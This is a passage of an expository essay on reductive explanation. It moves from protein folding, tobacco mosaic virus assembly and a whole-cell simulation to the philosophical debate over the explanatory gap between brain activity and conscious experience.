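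This explains where folding ends but not how the chain gets there so fast. Anfinsen considered another enzyme, a staphylococcal nuclease with 149 amino acids and no disulfide bonds. If each amino acid can take only four positions, the chain has 4¹⁴⁹, or about 10⁹⁰, possible shapes. Yet it refolds in two phases with half-times of about 50 and 200 milliseconds, so folding cannot be a random search through those shapes. He suggested that folding starts in a few short stretches that repeatedly gain and lose their final form, and then spreads. To test this, his group used antibodies that bind one end of the chain only when it has its natural shape. When separated from the rest of the chain, this piece had that shape about 0.02 per cent of the time, far more often than expected by chance.

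### Corrections and exceptions

Many textbooks add that ribonuclease with all its disulfide bonds broken recovers completely if one removes the chemicals and leaves it in air. Gambardella, Notari and colleagues (2022), in *The Anfinsen Dogma*, checked the original papers and found that the first attempts had restored only 12 to 19 per cent of the activity, while later ones reported 80 to 100 per cent. When they repeated the procedure, they never got more than 49 per cent. Adding a trace of mercaptoethanol, less than one molecule per molecule of enzyme, raised the figure to 82 per cent, and a different mixture for reshuffling the bonds raised it to about 100. They suspect that Anfinsen's samples contained leftover mercaptoethanol.

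Most of the lower yields that Gambardella and colleagues measured were still well above what chance would produce. Of the 105 possible pairings, 60 contain no natural bond, 32 contain one, 12 contain two and one contains all four. (Three is impossible, because the last two cysteines would then have to pair correctly too.) Even if every molecule with two or more natural bonds were fully active, random pairing would give only 13/105, or 12 per cent, of full activity. The group's correction means that the chain often gets stuck in a wrong pairing without help, but the scrambling experiment, which always included mercaptoethanol, still supports Anfinsen's conclusion.

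Cells help proteins fold. Ribonuclease took hours to refold in the test tube, though a cell makes a chain of that length in about two minutes. The discrepancy led Anfinsen and his colleagues to an enzyme that speeds up folding by reshuffling disulfide bonds at random. Cells also contain chaperones, proteins that bind unfolded chains and keep them from clumping together. Some proteins rarely fold properly without chaperones, although most chaperones do not act as a template for the final shape.

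Insulin is a more serious exception. When Anfinsen's group treated finished insulin with the reshuffling enzyme, its bonds became scrambled and it stopped working. Cells make insulin by first building a longer chain, which folds, and then cutting a piece out of the middle. The finished molecule therefore no longer contains everything that determined its shape, so an explanation of that shape has to include the longer chain.

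The chemist Loren Williams, in *The Anfinsen Postulate*, thinks that amyloids, the fibrous clumps of protein found in Alzheimer's disease, partly falsify Anfinsen's model, because at high concentrations chains of almost any sequence tend to stack into sheets. *Beyond Misfolding* replies that the model covers only the shape of a single molecule, not what many molecules do together. On either view, the clumps result from the same kinds of attraction between chains. Amyloids are a problem for the slogan that sequence determines structure, but not for the idea that the parts, their interactions and their surroundings determine it.

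### A virus made from two ingredients

The tobacco mosaic virus is a hollow rod 300 nanometres long and 18 wide. *Plant Virus Nanoparticles Combat Cancer* describes it as 95 per cent protein and 5 per cent RNA. The protein consists of about 2,100 identical subunits, which wind around the RNA in a helix. Each subunit is attached to three of the RNA's building blocks.

In 1955 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams, at the University of California, purified the protein and RNA of tobacco mosaic virus separately and then mixed them. According to the blog virology.ws, the mixture formed infectious rods of normal length, whereas protein without RNA formed noninfectious clumps. Time magazine reported that the two men did not want anyone to say they had "created life". But their result challenged vitalism, the view that living things depend on something beyond chemistry.

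Biologists call this self-assembly. *A “poly-matter network” conception of biological inheritance* explains that the term means only the molecules that end up in the structure take part in building it. According to Butler (1999), in *Self–assembly of tobacco mosaic virus*, the virus's protein subunits first form a disk of two rings, and one particular loop of the viral RNA slips into the hole in the middle. This explains why the protein coats the virus's own RNA in preference to other RNA in the cell.

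The first experiment did not show what each ingredient contributes. Many virologists thought that the RNA merely held the rod together. Fraenkel-Conrat then made hybrids, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg describes in his lecture notes, *Virus Genetics*. One hybrid had RNA from the standard strain and protein from a strain that infects ribgrass. Antibodies against the ribgrass strain disabled it and antibodies against the standard strain did not, so its surface was that of the ribgrass virus. Its offspring, however, were standard virus with standard protein. The opposite hybrid gave the corresponding result. RNA with no detectable protein could also infect plants, though much less efficiently than the whole virus. According to *Evolution of Virology*, two laboratories independently discovered in 1956 that the RNA is responsible for infection.

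Protein and RNA are enough to explain the virus's rod structure, but its ability to infect also depends on the plant cell. The virus has no machinery for copying its RNA or making protein, so it has to use the cell's.

### A bacterium in a computer

The J. Craig Venter Institute made the bacterium JCVI-syn3A by stripping down the genome of a natural bacterium until little remained beyond what it needs to grow and divide. JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes, while a typical bacterium has several thousand. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its whole life cycle, from a newborn cell to two daughter cells.

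They combined four kinds of calculation, which the newsletter Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* lists:

- Ordinary differential equations for metabolism, where the molecules are so numerous that average concentrations are good enough.
- Random events for copying genes into RNA, because a cell has only one or two copies of each gene and chance matters.
- Random events on a three-dimensional grid for processes that depend on where molecules are, such as making proteins from RNA.
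- A moving chain for the chromosome, jostled by the molecules around it.

The four calculations affect one another. For example, how fast the simulated cell copies its DNA depends on how much raw material its metabolism has made, and its membrane grows as new fats and proteins enter it.

The team ran 50 simulations, which took 15,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer, according to the Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Each ran on two graphics processors for four to six days. Copying the chromosome slowed everything else down until the team gave that task its own processor. The real cell takes about 105 minutes to divide, and the simulated cells were on average within two minutes of that, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.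 Thornburg and colleagues also got realistic values for RNA lifetimes, protein amounts and the number of ribosomes, the machines that make protein. Random events made each simulated cell different, and the model predicts how unequally a cell's contents are divided between its two daughters.

### Three steps

In all three explanations, researchers describe what they want to explain as a structure or a function, identify the parts and how they interact, and then show that these interactions produce the structure or function. Philosophers call this reductive explanation.

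| | Ribonuclease | Tobacco mosaic virus | JCVI-syn3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | A folded shape that cuts RNA | A rod of fixed length that can infect a plant | Growth and division in about 105 minutes |
| Parts | 124 amino acids in a chain, and the solution around them | About 2,100 protein subunits and one RNA molecule (plus a plant cell, for infection) | The products of 493 genes, and nutrients |
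| Interactions | Attractions, repulsions and disulfide bonds | Binding between subunits, and between subunits and RNA | Chemical reactions, diffusion and binding |
| How researchers showed that the parts suffice | By letting the chain refold | By mixing the ingredients | By simulation |

The last row contains an important difference. Anfinsen and Fraenkel-Conrat put the parts together and let the final structure form, without calculating anything about it. Their experiments therefore show that the parts fix the whole, at least in our world, but not that anyone could deduce the whole from the parts. Such results are compatible with strong emergence as Broad described it. Similarly, if someone assembled a brain from neurons and found that it was conscious, it would remain unclear whether the experience followed from the neurons or from an additional law.

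We can rule out strong emergence for proteins because we understand the interactions involved. Chemists know why oily amino acids avoid water and why opposite charges attract, and they can simulate these forces on a computer and watch a chain fold. *Inactivation and reactivation of ribonuclease A studied by computer simulation* noted in 2012 that most such attempts had dealt with very small proteins, roughly half the size of ribonuclease or less. But the obstacle is computing power, and nobody has found a protein whose folding requires a special law.

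### What counts as first principles

Nobody can derive a bacterium from quantum mechanics the way Heitler and London derived the chemical bond. The group behind the cell model notes in *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell* that there is no small set of equations for a cell as there is for a hydrogen atom. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* reports that simulations that follow the motion of individual molecules in detail can cover only short stretches of a cell's life. The 2026 model instead uses reaction rates, which average over such details, and microscope images of real cells constrain how its membrane grows.

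An earlier model of the same bacterium shows where such numbers come from. Thornburg, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, simulated only the copying and use of genes, and they listed the origin of each rate. Many came from experiments, often on the better-known bacterium *E. coli*. For instance, they assumed that ribosomes add five amino acids per second to a growing protein. They adjusted other numbers to fit:

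- They chose the strength with which DNA's building blocks bind to the copying enzyme so as to make copying as fast as possible, because the cell has to finish within 105 minutes.
- They lengthened the half-life of messenger RNA from one minute to four. With the shorter value, the simulated cell could not double its proteins in time. The longer one also agreed better with published data on how much RNA bacteria contain.
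- They made the cell read most genes more or less often in proportion to how much of each protein the group's earlier measurements had found in it.

The first kind of input seems legitimate. Chemists can study and explain how fast a ribosome works without reference to when the cell will divide. If a model combines many such facts and its simulated cell divides on time, the model has explained something. The adjusted numbers are different. If a model's rate for each gene is set using the measured amount of protein, the fact that it produces the right amount explains little. In practice, "first principles" in biology means starting from parts and interactions at the level below, rather than from fundamental physics, without putting in the result one wants to explain.

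By this standard, the match to within two minutes is impressive but not a fully independent test, because the team repeatedly used experiments to refine the simulation as well as to test it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. The model also gets many different quantities right at once, which is better evidence because it is harder to tune them all together.

The list of parts is also incomplete. In 2019, the functions of 91 of the 452 genes that code for proteins were unclear. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, the cell cannot live without 30 of these. Biologists expect the 30 genes to have chemical functions, since the genes they already understand do, and they know which experiments would show what those functions are. Few would conclude from the gap that life in this bacterium may depend on something non-physical.

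### Prediction without derivation

At the end of his lecture, Anfinsen looked forward to biologists predicting a protein's shape from its genetic sequence. Machine learning can now largely do this for single proteins with a stable shape. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. A public database now offers predictions for over 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

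AlphaFold 2 got these results by learning from well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, not by calculating the forces on each atom. For a new protein, it also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. This is excellent evidence about the shape, but it doesn't explain why the chain folds, since a ribonuclease molecule can fold in a test tube without any information about related proteins.

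Researchers disagree somewhat about how much physics such networks learn. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold 2 could tell good structures from bad ones without information from related proteins, and argued that it had learned something like an energy function. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on proteins bound to small molecules. They altered the amino acids that hold the small molecule in place so that it should no longer bind there. The programs often still put it there, as if they had memorized similar examples.

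We could perfectly predict the shape of every protein and still not know why chains fold, which was Anfinsen's question. Conversely, Anfinsen had good reason to believe that the forces between atoms determine a protein's shape decades before anyone could reliably predict one. Similarly, a computer trained on enough brain scans and people's reports might be able to identify very accurately who is in pain. But it would rely on the link between neural activity and pain, which is what we want to explain.

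## What an explanation of experience would have to show

Philosophers have tried to say what an explanation of the link between neural activity and experience would have to show. They usually start with an explanation of something else, one that leaves nobody puzzled, and ask what makes it work.

### Why water boils

The philosopher Joseph Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), uses the boiling of water as an example. Water molecules attract one another and move at different speeds, and some of the fastest ones near the surface break away into the air. The escaping molecules exert a vapour pressure, which rises with temperature because the molecules move faster on average. When the vapour pressure equals atmospheric pressure, bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface. At sea level this happens at 100 °C.

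Levine argues that once we know enough of the details, we cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at that temperature while the rest of chemistry stays the same. We can also work out the boiling point at other air pressures. On top of Everest, the pressure is about a third of its sea-level value, so water boils at about 70 °C.

The explanation of water as H₂O only has to show that H₂O must behave as water does, so it doesn't matter that we can still imagine some other liquid that fills the lakes and boils at 100 °C. The explanation of the four-unit memory network also meets this standard, because nobody who has followed the network's arithmetic can conceive of it failing to repair a flipped unit.

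### Functional reduction and a priori entailment

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned such cases into a recipe, functional reduction, which Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, describes in three steps:

1. Define the target by its functional role. A gene, for example, is whatever encodes and transmits genetic information.
2. Find the realiser, which for genes is DNA.
3. Explain how the realiser does the job.

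The explanation depends on the definition. If a gene is whatever performs a certain function, and DNA performs that function, it makes no sense to ask why DNA is also a gene.

In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) defend a more general standard. Let P be all the facts of microphysics, including its laws, and let M be an ordinary fact, such as that there is water in the Pacific. They say that for M to be reductively explained, the statement "if P, then M" must be a priori, meaning that someone who understood it could know it by reasoning alone. We need experiments to learn P, but we should be able to infer M from P without further experiments.

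They add three things to P:

- T says that P is all there is, apart from what follows from it. Microphysics alone does not rule out angels, or a ghostly second kind of heat that does the same work as moving molecules.
- I says who and when we are, like a "you are here" marker on a map. If the lakes of another planet contain a similar liquid made of something else, we need to know which planet is ours.
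- Q contains all the facts about experience, since whether something is red or hot may depend on the sensations it causes.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that P, Q, T and I together entail the ordinary facts about water, heat and life. The facts about particles determine the shape, composition and movements of large objects, and Q determines how those objects look and feel to people. Someone who knew all this about the Pacific would know that it contained water. When we ask whether physics can explain experience, we are asking whether P, T and I entail Q. Chalmers and Jackson take no side on this question.

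The deduction does not require a perfect definition. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true, but we can tell that he doesn't know it, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge and failed. In the same way, an explanation of pain can succeed without a definition that covers every case, as long as someone who understood what pain is and knew all the physical facts could work out which creatures were in pain.

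### The step that fails for pain

Philosophers' usual example of a neural state is the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry signals of dull or burning pain. They use it as a stand-in for whatever activity really goes with pain. Kim's recipe would then give this argument:

- Pain is whatever state injury causes and that in turn causes withdrawal, complaint and later avoidance.
- In humans, C-fibre firing is that state.
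- So in humans, pain is C-fibre firing.

Neuroscientists could establish a more accurate version of the second line, and the conclusion follows from the two lines. The problem is in the first line. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, agrees that the role is part of what we mean by pain, and that C-fibres may explain how that role is filled. But we also mean a state that feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit that feeling better than a different feeling or no feeling. If we define pain by its role alone, the derivation is valid, but it shows only that something fills the role.

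Levine makes the same point about colour. Suppose we had a complete account of what happens in the visual system when someone looks at a ripe apple or a cucumber. We could explain how people tell the two apart, but we could just as easily imagine the same processes going with the opposite experiences, so that apples looked the way cucumbers do now. Levine calls this failure to explain why a process goes with one experience rather than another the explanatory gap.

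Someone might reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant from anything deeper, and few people object. Levine answers that a physicalist should expect unexplained facts only in fundamental physics. Experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems, and everything else about such systems, like the growth of a bacterium, can be understood from the levels below. This is a good reply to physicalists, but it does not answer someone who thinks that the basic laws of nature include psychophysical ones.

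The gap may also reflect what we don't know yet, as the gap between atoms and chemical bonds did in 1925. Two well-known arguments are meant to show that no discovery about the brain could close it. Chalmers notes in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that such arguments move from a gap in what we can know to a gap in the world.

### The scientist who has never seen red

In 1982 Frank Jackson, then an opponent of physicalism, imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has studied the neurophysiology of vision through a black-and-white screen and knows everything physical there is to know about it. Then someone lets her out, and she sees a ripe tomato. His argument runs as follows:

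1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So the physical facts are not all the facts, and physicalism is false.

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks we underestimate how much someone who knew all the physical facts could work out. Most critics accept that she learns something but deny that it is a new fact.

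According to the ability reply, which David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow developed, Mary gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, just as someone who knows all about the mechanics of cycling still has to learn to ride. This fits much of what happens to Mary, but a person can know what an experience is like without having all of these abilities. When we look at one particular shade of red, we know what it is like to see it. A minute later, most of us could not pick it out from its closest neighbours on a paint chart or imagine it exactly.

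Earl Conee suggested that Mary gains acquaintance with red, much as someone who has read everything about a city comes to know it in a new way by visiting, without necessarily learning any new facts about it. Levine describes a similar reply, that knowing what a state is like requires being in it, so Mary's new knowledge amounts to her new experience. Martine Nida-Rümelin described a case that challenges the appeal to acquaintance. Before Mary sees any tomatoes or sky, she visits a room decorated with patches of colour that nobody has named for her. She is now acquainted with red and blue, but she can still wonder which of them other people experience when they look at a clear sky. When she finds out, she seems to learn which of two possibilities is true, something she had not learned from acquaintance alone.

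A physicalist can accept even this by saying that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Terence Horgan pointed out that "physical information" can mean either information in the vocabulary of physical science, all of which Mary had, or information about physical events, however we express it. When Mary thinks "so this is what red looks like", her thought may be about the very brain process she had already studied, in which case the argument does not refute physicalism. But a physicalist who replies this way concedes that Mary could not deduce what red is like from what she knew, which is the part of the argument that matters most for explanation. Jackson later rejected his argument's conclusion and accepted physicalism.

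### The duplicate without experience

The other argument asks us to imagine a world physically identical to ours, down to the last particle, in which nobody experiences anything. Philosophers call its inhabitants zombies. They talk about their toothaches as we do, because their brains and mouths work exactly like ours. Chalmers uses this case, together with that of the colour scientist, to support his claim that consciousness is strongly emergent. The argument has three premises:

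1. We can conceive of such a world, and no amount of further reasoning would reveal a contradiction in it.
2. If we can conceive of a world in this way, then it is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not necessarily fix the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise follows from what physicalism means, so critics attack the other two. Perhaps the zombie world seems coherent only because we know too little. Someone ignorant of chemistry can imagine H₂O that never boils, until they learn about vapour pressure. Levine answers that however much we add to the neural account, it still seems coherent that all of it could happen without experience. This is true of existing accounts, which all describe structure and function, but it does not prove that nobody will ever find one that works differently.

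Even if the zombie world is conceivable, it may not be possible. People once could not rule out that water was an element. But if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else, since "water" and "H₂O" refer to one substance. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained that it seems otherwise because we imagine another liquid that looks and behaves like water, which is possible, and mistake it for water. He argued that this explanation does not work for pain. A state that feels exactly like pain is pain, so if we can imagine that feeling without C-fibre firing, we have imagined pain without the firing. He concluded that pain and C-fibre firing are not identical.

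Levine accepts the contrast but not the conclusion. He says that even clear ideas may not match what is possible. Conceivability is a guide to what we understand, so our ability to conceive of a zombie shows that we have not explained experience, but leaves open whether experience is physical. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, he has since come to doubt that physicalism can explain experience, and has moved towards strong emergentism.

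Chalmers and Jackson reply that the water case does not help the physicalist. Someone who knew all the facts about H₂O and what fills our lakes could deduce that water is H₂O. They think the same is true of every other clear case where scientists have discovered a necessary truth. If pain is necessarily C-fibre firing, but nobody could deduce this even from all the physical facts, then this necessity is unlike the necessity in any of those cases.

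Katalin Balog objected that a zombie could use the same argument. It would say that it is conscious, that it can conceive of a duplicate of itself that isn't, and that physicalism is therefore false. But physicalism is true in the zombie's world, so if the zombie's premises are true, its reasoning must be faulty. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the zombie's statement "I am conscious" is false, or neither true nor false. It is still awkward for the argument that whatever physically causes us to find it convincing would also cause zombies to say that they find it convincing.

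### Concepts that come from having the experience

If experience is physical, we would like to know why it is the only physical thing we cannot deduce from a physical description. Many physicalists answer that we think about experience using unusual concepts, which philosophers call phenomenal concepts. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, describes the usual form of this view, though he doesn't think it explains why we feel that there is an explanatory gap. On this view, we think of water as the clear, tasteless liquid that flows in rivers, so we can look for something physical that fits that description. We think of pain directly, as this feeling, so we have no description to match against the physical facts.

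In an earlier account, Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. When we put a word in quotation marks, we use the word itself to refer to it. Similarly, we can think "the experience: …" and fill the gap with an experience we are having or an imagined copy of one. Someone who has never had the experience has nothing to put in the gap. This would explain why Mary cannot form the concept while she is in her room, and why we can always think of a brain state without thinking of the feeling, even if they are the same thing.

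A critic might object that if we can think of one thing in two such different ways, it must have two properties by which we identify it, as we identify Venus by its place in the morning sky and its place in the evening sky. One of these properties would then be the feeling itself, separate from anything physical, so the problem would remain. Levine replies that neither property has to be a non-physical quality. The same physical state can be what I am experiencing now and also what normally causes a certain kind of behaviour, and both of these are relations that the state has to other things.

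Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, raises a more general difficulty for attempts to explain the gap by some feature of our concepts. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of ourselves that lacks the feature, then the feature is as hard to explain physically as experience is. If we can't, then zombies, which are physical duplicates of us without experience, have the feature too. But zombies, he says, don't know what red is like as we do, so the feature does not explain what is special about our knowledge of experience.

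Physicalists can reply that having a state and using it to refer to itself is an ordinary physical process, which sounds mysterious only when we describe it with the concepts we are trying to explain. I find no decisive answer here, because the two sides disagree about whether a zombie differs from us in what it knows. Either way, phenomenal concepts might explain why a physical account of pain would always seem to leave something out, but they do not provide that account.

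### Identities that nobody derives

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the standard is wrong. In their view, nobody can deduce a priori even that water is H₂O, yet everyone accepts that chemists have explained water. As Chalmers and Jackson report the argument, we decide what counts as water partly from background scientific knowledge and general principles such as simplicity. For instance, we reject ghostly heat because a world without it is simpler, not because we have deduced that it doesn't exist.

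Chalmers and Jackson answer that we use simplicity to discover P and T, which tell us what the world is like. Once we know P and T, we no longer need simplicity to decide whether the world contains water. We can even apply the word "water" to imaginary worlds that are not simple. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects that the deduction needs principles linking the microphysical level to the everyday one, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without making their thesis trivial. Polger points out in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that the dispute matters because some arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast with cases like water. If water fails the test too, then failing it is not evidence that something is non-physical.

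On the rival standard, we infer identities from evidence. Lipton's example is light, which always occurs with photons because light is a stream of photons, not because photons cause it. Papineau thinks we can support an identity between pain and a brain state in the same way, by finding that they occur together and have the same causes and effects. He adds a more general argument. Pain makes us pull our hands away from hot stoves, and physical causes seem to be enough to explain such movements. If pain were not physical, it is hard to see how it could affect them.

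Papineau also denies that an identity needs explaining. We can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, but it makes no sense to ask why Clemens was Twain, since there is only one man. If pain is C-fibre firing, asking why C-fibre firing goes with pain is the same kind of mistake. Papineau thinks we keep asking because we never quite believe the identity. We still picture pain as something extra that the brain produces, and then wonder why the brain produces it.

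Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who knew enough about Clemens, including which books he published and under what name, could deduce that he was Twain. We don't ask for an explanation of this identity because the other facts already make it obvious. No other facts make it obvious in this way that pain is C-fibre firing, so we would have to add that identity to our theory as a separate assumption, just as a dualist adds a psychophysical law. The two theories would disagree about what exists, but neither would explain more than the other.

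Although Papineau is right that "why is this thing itself?" is a bad question, we can still ask which identity is true, and here the missing derivation has practical consequences. Levine imagines creatures with a hydraulic nervous system, in which the opening of "D-valves" does what C-fibre firing does in us. If pain is C-fibre firing, these creatures feel none, but if it is the state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves open, they do feel pain. Everything we observe in humans fits both hypotheses.

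The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that we can exclude the second hypothesis because C-fibres alone explain the effects of pain in humans, so D-valves have no place in the identity. Levine objects that this assumes that whatever causes pain's effects also determines how pain feels. If we knew what made C-fibre firing hurt, we could check whether D-valves had the same property. For water, we do know which properties of the molecules make it boil, so we can predict how other liquids will behave.

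### Four questions for a theory

An account of experience can succeed in part, so it helps to ask four separate questions about it:

- Can we use it to work out which systems have experience, including ones that cannot tell us?
- Can we work out which experience a system has, such as pain and not an itch?
- Can we work out how experiences resemble one another, for example why orange looks more like red than like green?
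- Can we understand why there is any experience at all?

An account like that of boiling water would give us all four. A well-supported identity or psychophysical law might answer the first two, if we could find out exactly which one was correct. It would leave the last unanswered or, if Papineau is right, show that the last was a bad question.

Resemblance is where researchers have made the most progress, and colour is the best example. People with typical colour vision have three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells that we use for seeing colour. Each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, but more strongly to some than to others. If I(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ and s(λ) is the sensitivity of one cone type, then the response of that type is roughly

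response = Σ I(λ) × s(λ), added up over all wavelengths.

The cones therefore reduce any light to three numbers. Two lights that give the same three numbers look the same in the same surroundings, which is why a mixture of red and green light can match a pure yellow. Because there are only three numbers, colours of light can vary in at most three independent ways, such as hue, saturation and brightness. Someone with only two working cone types should be able to match any light using two others instead of three, and experiments confirm this.

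Similarity depends on later stages of processing too. In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned people's brains while they looked at different colours. In V4 and a neighbouring visual area, the patterns of activity were ordered like the colour circle, with similar colours producing similar patterns. The patterns in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, did not have this order, although a computer could identify the colour most accurately from them. Activity can therefore carry a lot of information about a colour without being organised by how similar colours look to us.

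Other researchers have mapped the similarities themselves. In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues found that a large difference between two colours looks smaller than the sum of the small differences between them. The standard geometrical models of colour therefore cannot be quite right, because in them the steps along the shortest route between two colours add up to the whole distance, even if the space is curved.

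In 2025 Genji Kawakita and colleagues used such similarities to address the old question of whether your red is like mine. They asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. Then they had a computer match one group's judgements to another's using only the pattern of similarities, not the identities of the colours. For groups with typical colour vision, the colours lined up correctly, with red matched to red. The matching failed between people with typical colour vision and colour-blind people.

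This work also bears on which experience someone has. If colours were arranged in a perfectly symmetrical circle, we could swap red with green throughout without changing any of the similarities between colours. The successful matching suggests that the real arrangement is asymmetrical enough to rule out many such swaps. The matching does not rule out that two people's experiences have the same pattern of similarities but differ in every individual quality.

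Block thinks a physicalist should hold that when two experiences are alike, they are alike because of some physical similarity between them. If pain in humans and pain in octopuses feel the same but have different realisers, the physicalist needs to say what the realisers have in common physically that makes the pains feel alike, and not just that each fills the pain role. The results from V4 suggest where to look for such a similarity in human colour vision, though a correlation between two patterns does not establish that one is the reason for the other.

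None of this explains why seeing colours feels like anything. Paint shops use instruments that measure light and calculate how different two shades will look to a customer. These calculations reproduce much of the structure of human colour experience, but nobody thinks the instruments see colour. In 2024, Kawakita and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 their questions about similarity, and its answers matched those of people with typical colour vision well. GPT-4 could have learned this pattern from human writing about colour, so the match is poor evidence that it experiences colour.

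Kim made much the same distinction in 2005. He argued that similarities and differences between experiences can be reduced functionally, because they affect what we can tell apart. For example, a driver who could not distinguish red from green would behave differently at traffic lights. But if everyone's experiences of red and green had always been swapped, we would all still stop at the same lights. Kim concluded that how each colour looks in itself cannot be reduced functionally.

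## Is consciousness like life before molecular biology?

Kim's conclusion implies that we could know everything an experience does and still have something left to explain. Vitalists are often said to have made the same mistake about life. Some of them believed in a non-physical ingredient, and others, as Bechtel and Richardson note in *Vitalism* (1998), only in special principles that govern living things. Hardly any biologist believes either now, and some philosophers expect the hard problem to go the same way. Step by step, they argue:

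1. Life once seemed to be beyond any mechanical explanation.
2. Biologists then explained what living things do, and nothing about life remained unexplained.
3. Consciousness is like life in the ways that matter here.
4. So once neuroscientists explain what conscious beings do, nothing about consciousness will remain unexplained.

The conclusion is stronger than physicalism, because many physicalists accept that there is an explanatory gap, and anyone who believes the fourth line cannot.

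### Dennett's vitalist

Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), imagines a vitalist talking to molecular biologists. The vitalist grants that they may one day explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. The hard problem, he says, is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist only thinks he can imagine this. If someone watched the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A feed, copy its DNA and divide, and then asked whether it was also alive, we would wonder what they meant.

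Dennett also invents a neuroscientist called Crock, who writes a book about vision and leaves perception for later. This is a mistake because the analysis of what we see begins in the retina, and no separate job of perceiving remains at the end. Brain scientists used to make the same mistake. They thought the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain, as in television, and that the work of understanding it started there. Dennett thinks scientists who put off the question of how red looks are making Crock's mistake again.

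Crock is a caricature of Francis Crick, who worked on both life and consciousness. As a young man, Crick decided that his real interests were the subjects he gossiped about, which were the brain and the border between living and non-living things. In 1953 he and James Watson worked out that DNA has two strands, with the base A on one always paired with T on the other, and G with C. If one strand reads ATGC, the other must read TACG, so a cell that separates the strands can use each to rebuild the other. This explained how a molecule could do something that had seemed special to life. In 1966 Crick published a short book attacking vitalism.

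Crick later moved into neuroscience, and with Christof Koch he looked for the neural activity that accompanies conscious vision. But he was more cautious about experience than Dennett. At the end of a 1994 book on consciousness, he admitted that he had mostly brushed the redness of red aside and hoped for the best. In 2003 he and Koch wrote that attacking the problem directly seemed fruitless, and that finding the relevant neural activity might make it clearer. Base pairing solved a problem about copying, which everyone already understood as a function. Nobody has yet said what discovery about neurons could explain the redness of red in the same way.

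### Heat and light

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland prefer examples from physics. In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (1995), Patricia Churchland discusses heat, which many scientists around 1800 thought was a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot things to cold ones. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt drill grinding against a cannon barrel could boil water, and that the supply of heat never seemed to run out, although a stored fluid should have. Physicists eventually concluded that heat is the energy of moving molecules.

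Light is Paul Churchland's example. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated how fast a wave in the electric and magnetic fields should travel. In modern notation, the formula is

speed = 1/√(ε₀μ₀),

where ε₀ and μ₀ describe the strength of electric and magnetic effects in empty space. Physicists can measure these effects with electrical equipment on a bench. Maxwell got about 311,000 kilometres per second from the measurements he had. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed light itself at about 315,000, and Maxwell concluded that light was such a wave.

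Churchland imagines a philosopher of the period objecting that electromagnetic waves may explain reflection and refraction, but not why light is luminous. The philosopher adds that a blind physicist could know all about the waves without knowing what light is, and that we can conceive of a universe with all the same waves in which everything is dark. These last two objections have the same form as the Mary and zombie arguments, and they fail in the case of light.

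In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replies that the imagined philosopher is already talking about experience. The blind physicist lacks the experience of seeing. The dark universe only makes sense as one where the same waves enter the same eyes but nobody sees anything. Similarly, a theory of heat should explain how heat expands metals, starts fires and spreads from one object to another. Physicists can leave the question of why hot things feel hot to a theory of consciousness, which has to explain experience itself.

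I think Chalmers is right about these two examples. But the Churchlands also use the history of science to argue that explaining a phenomenon may lead us to abandon our concept of it. In *Consciousness*, Patricia Churchland (1983) mentions phlogiston, the crystal spheres of early astronomy and demonic possession, which scientists and doctors gave up without finding anything the words referred to. Scientists gave up caloric in the same way, whereas the word "light" turned out to refer to something physical. "Consciousness" could turn out to refer to something physical, to nothing, or to several different things.

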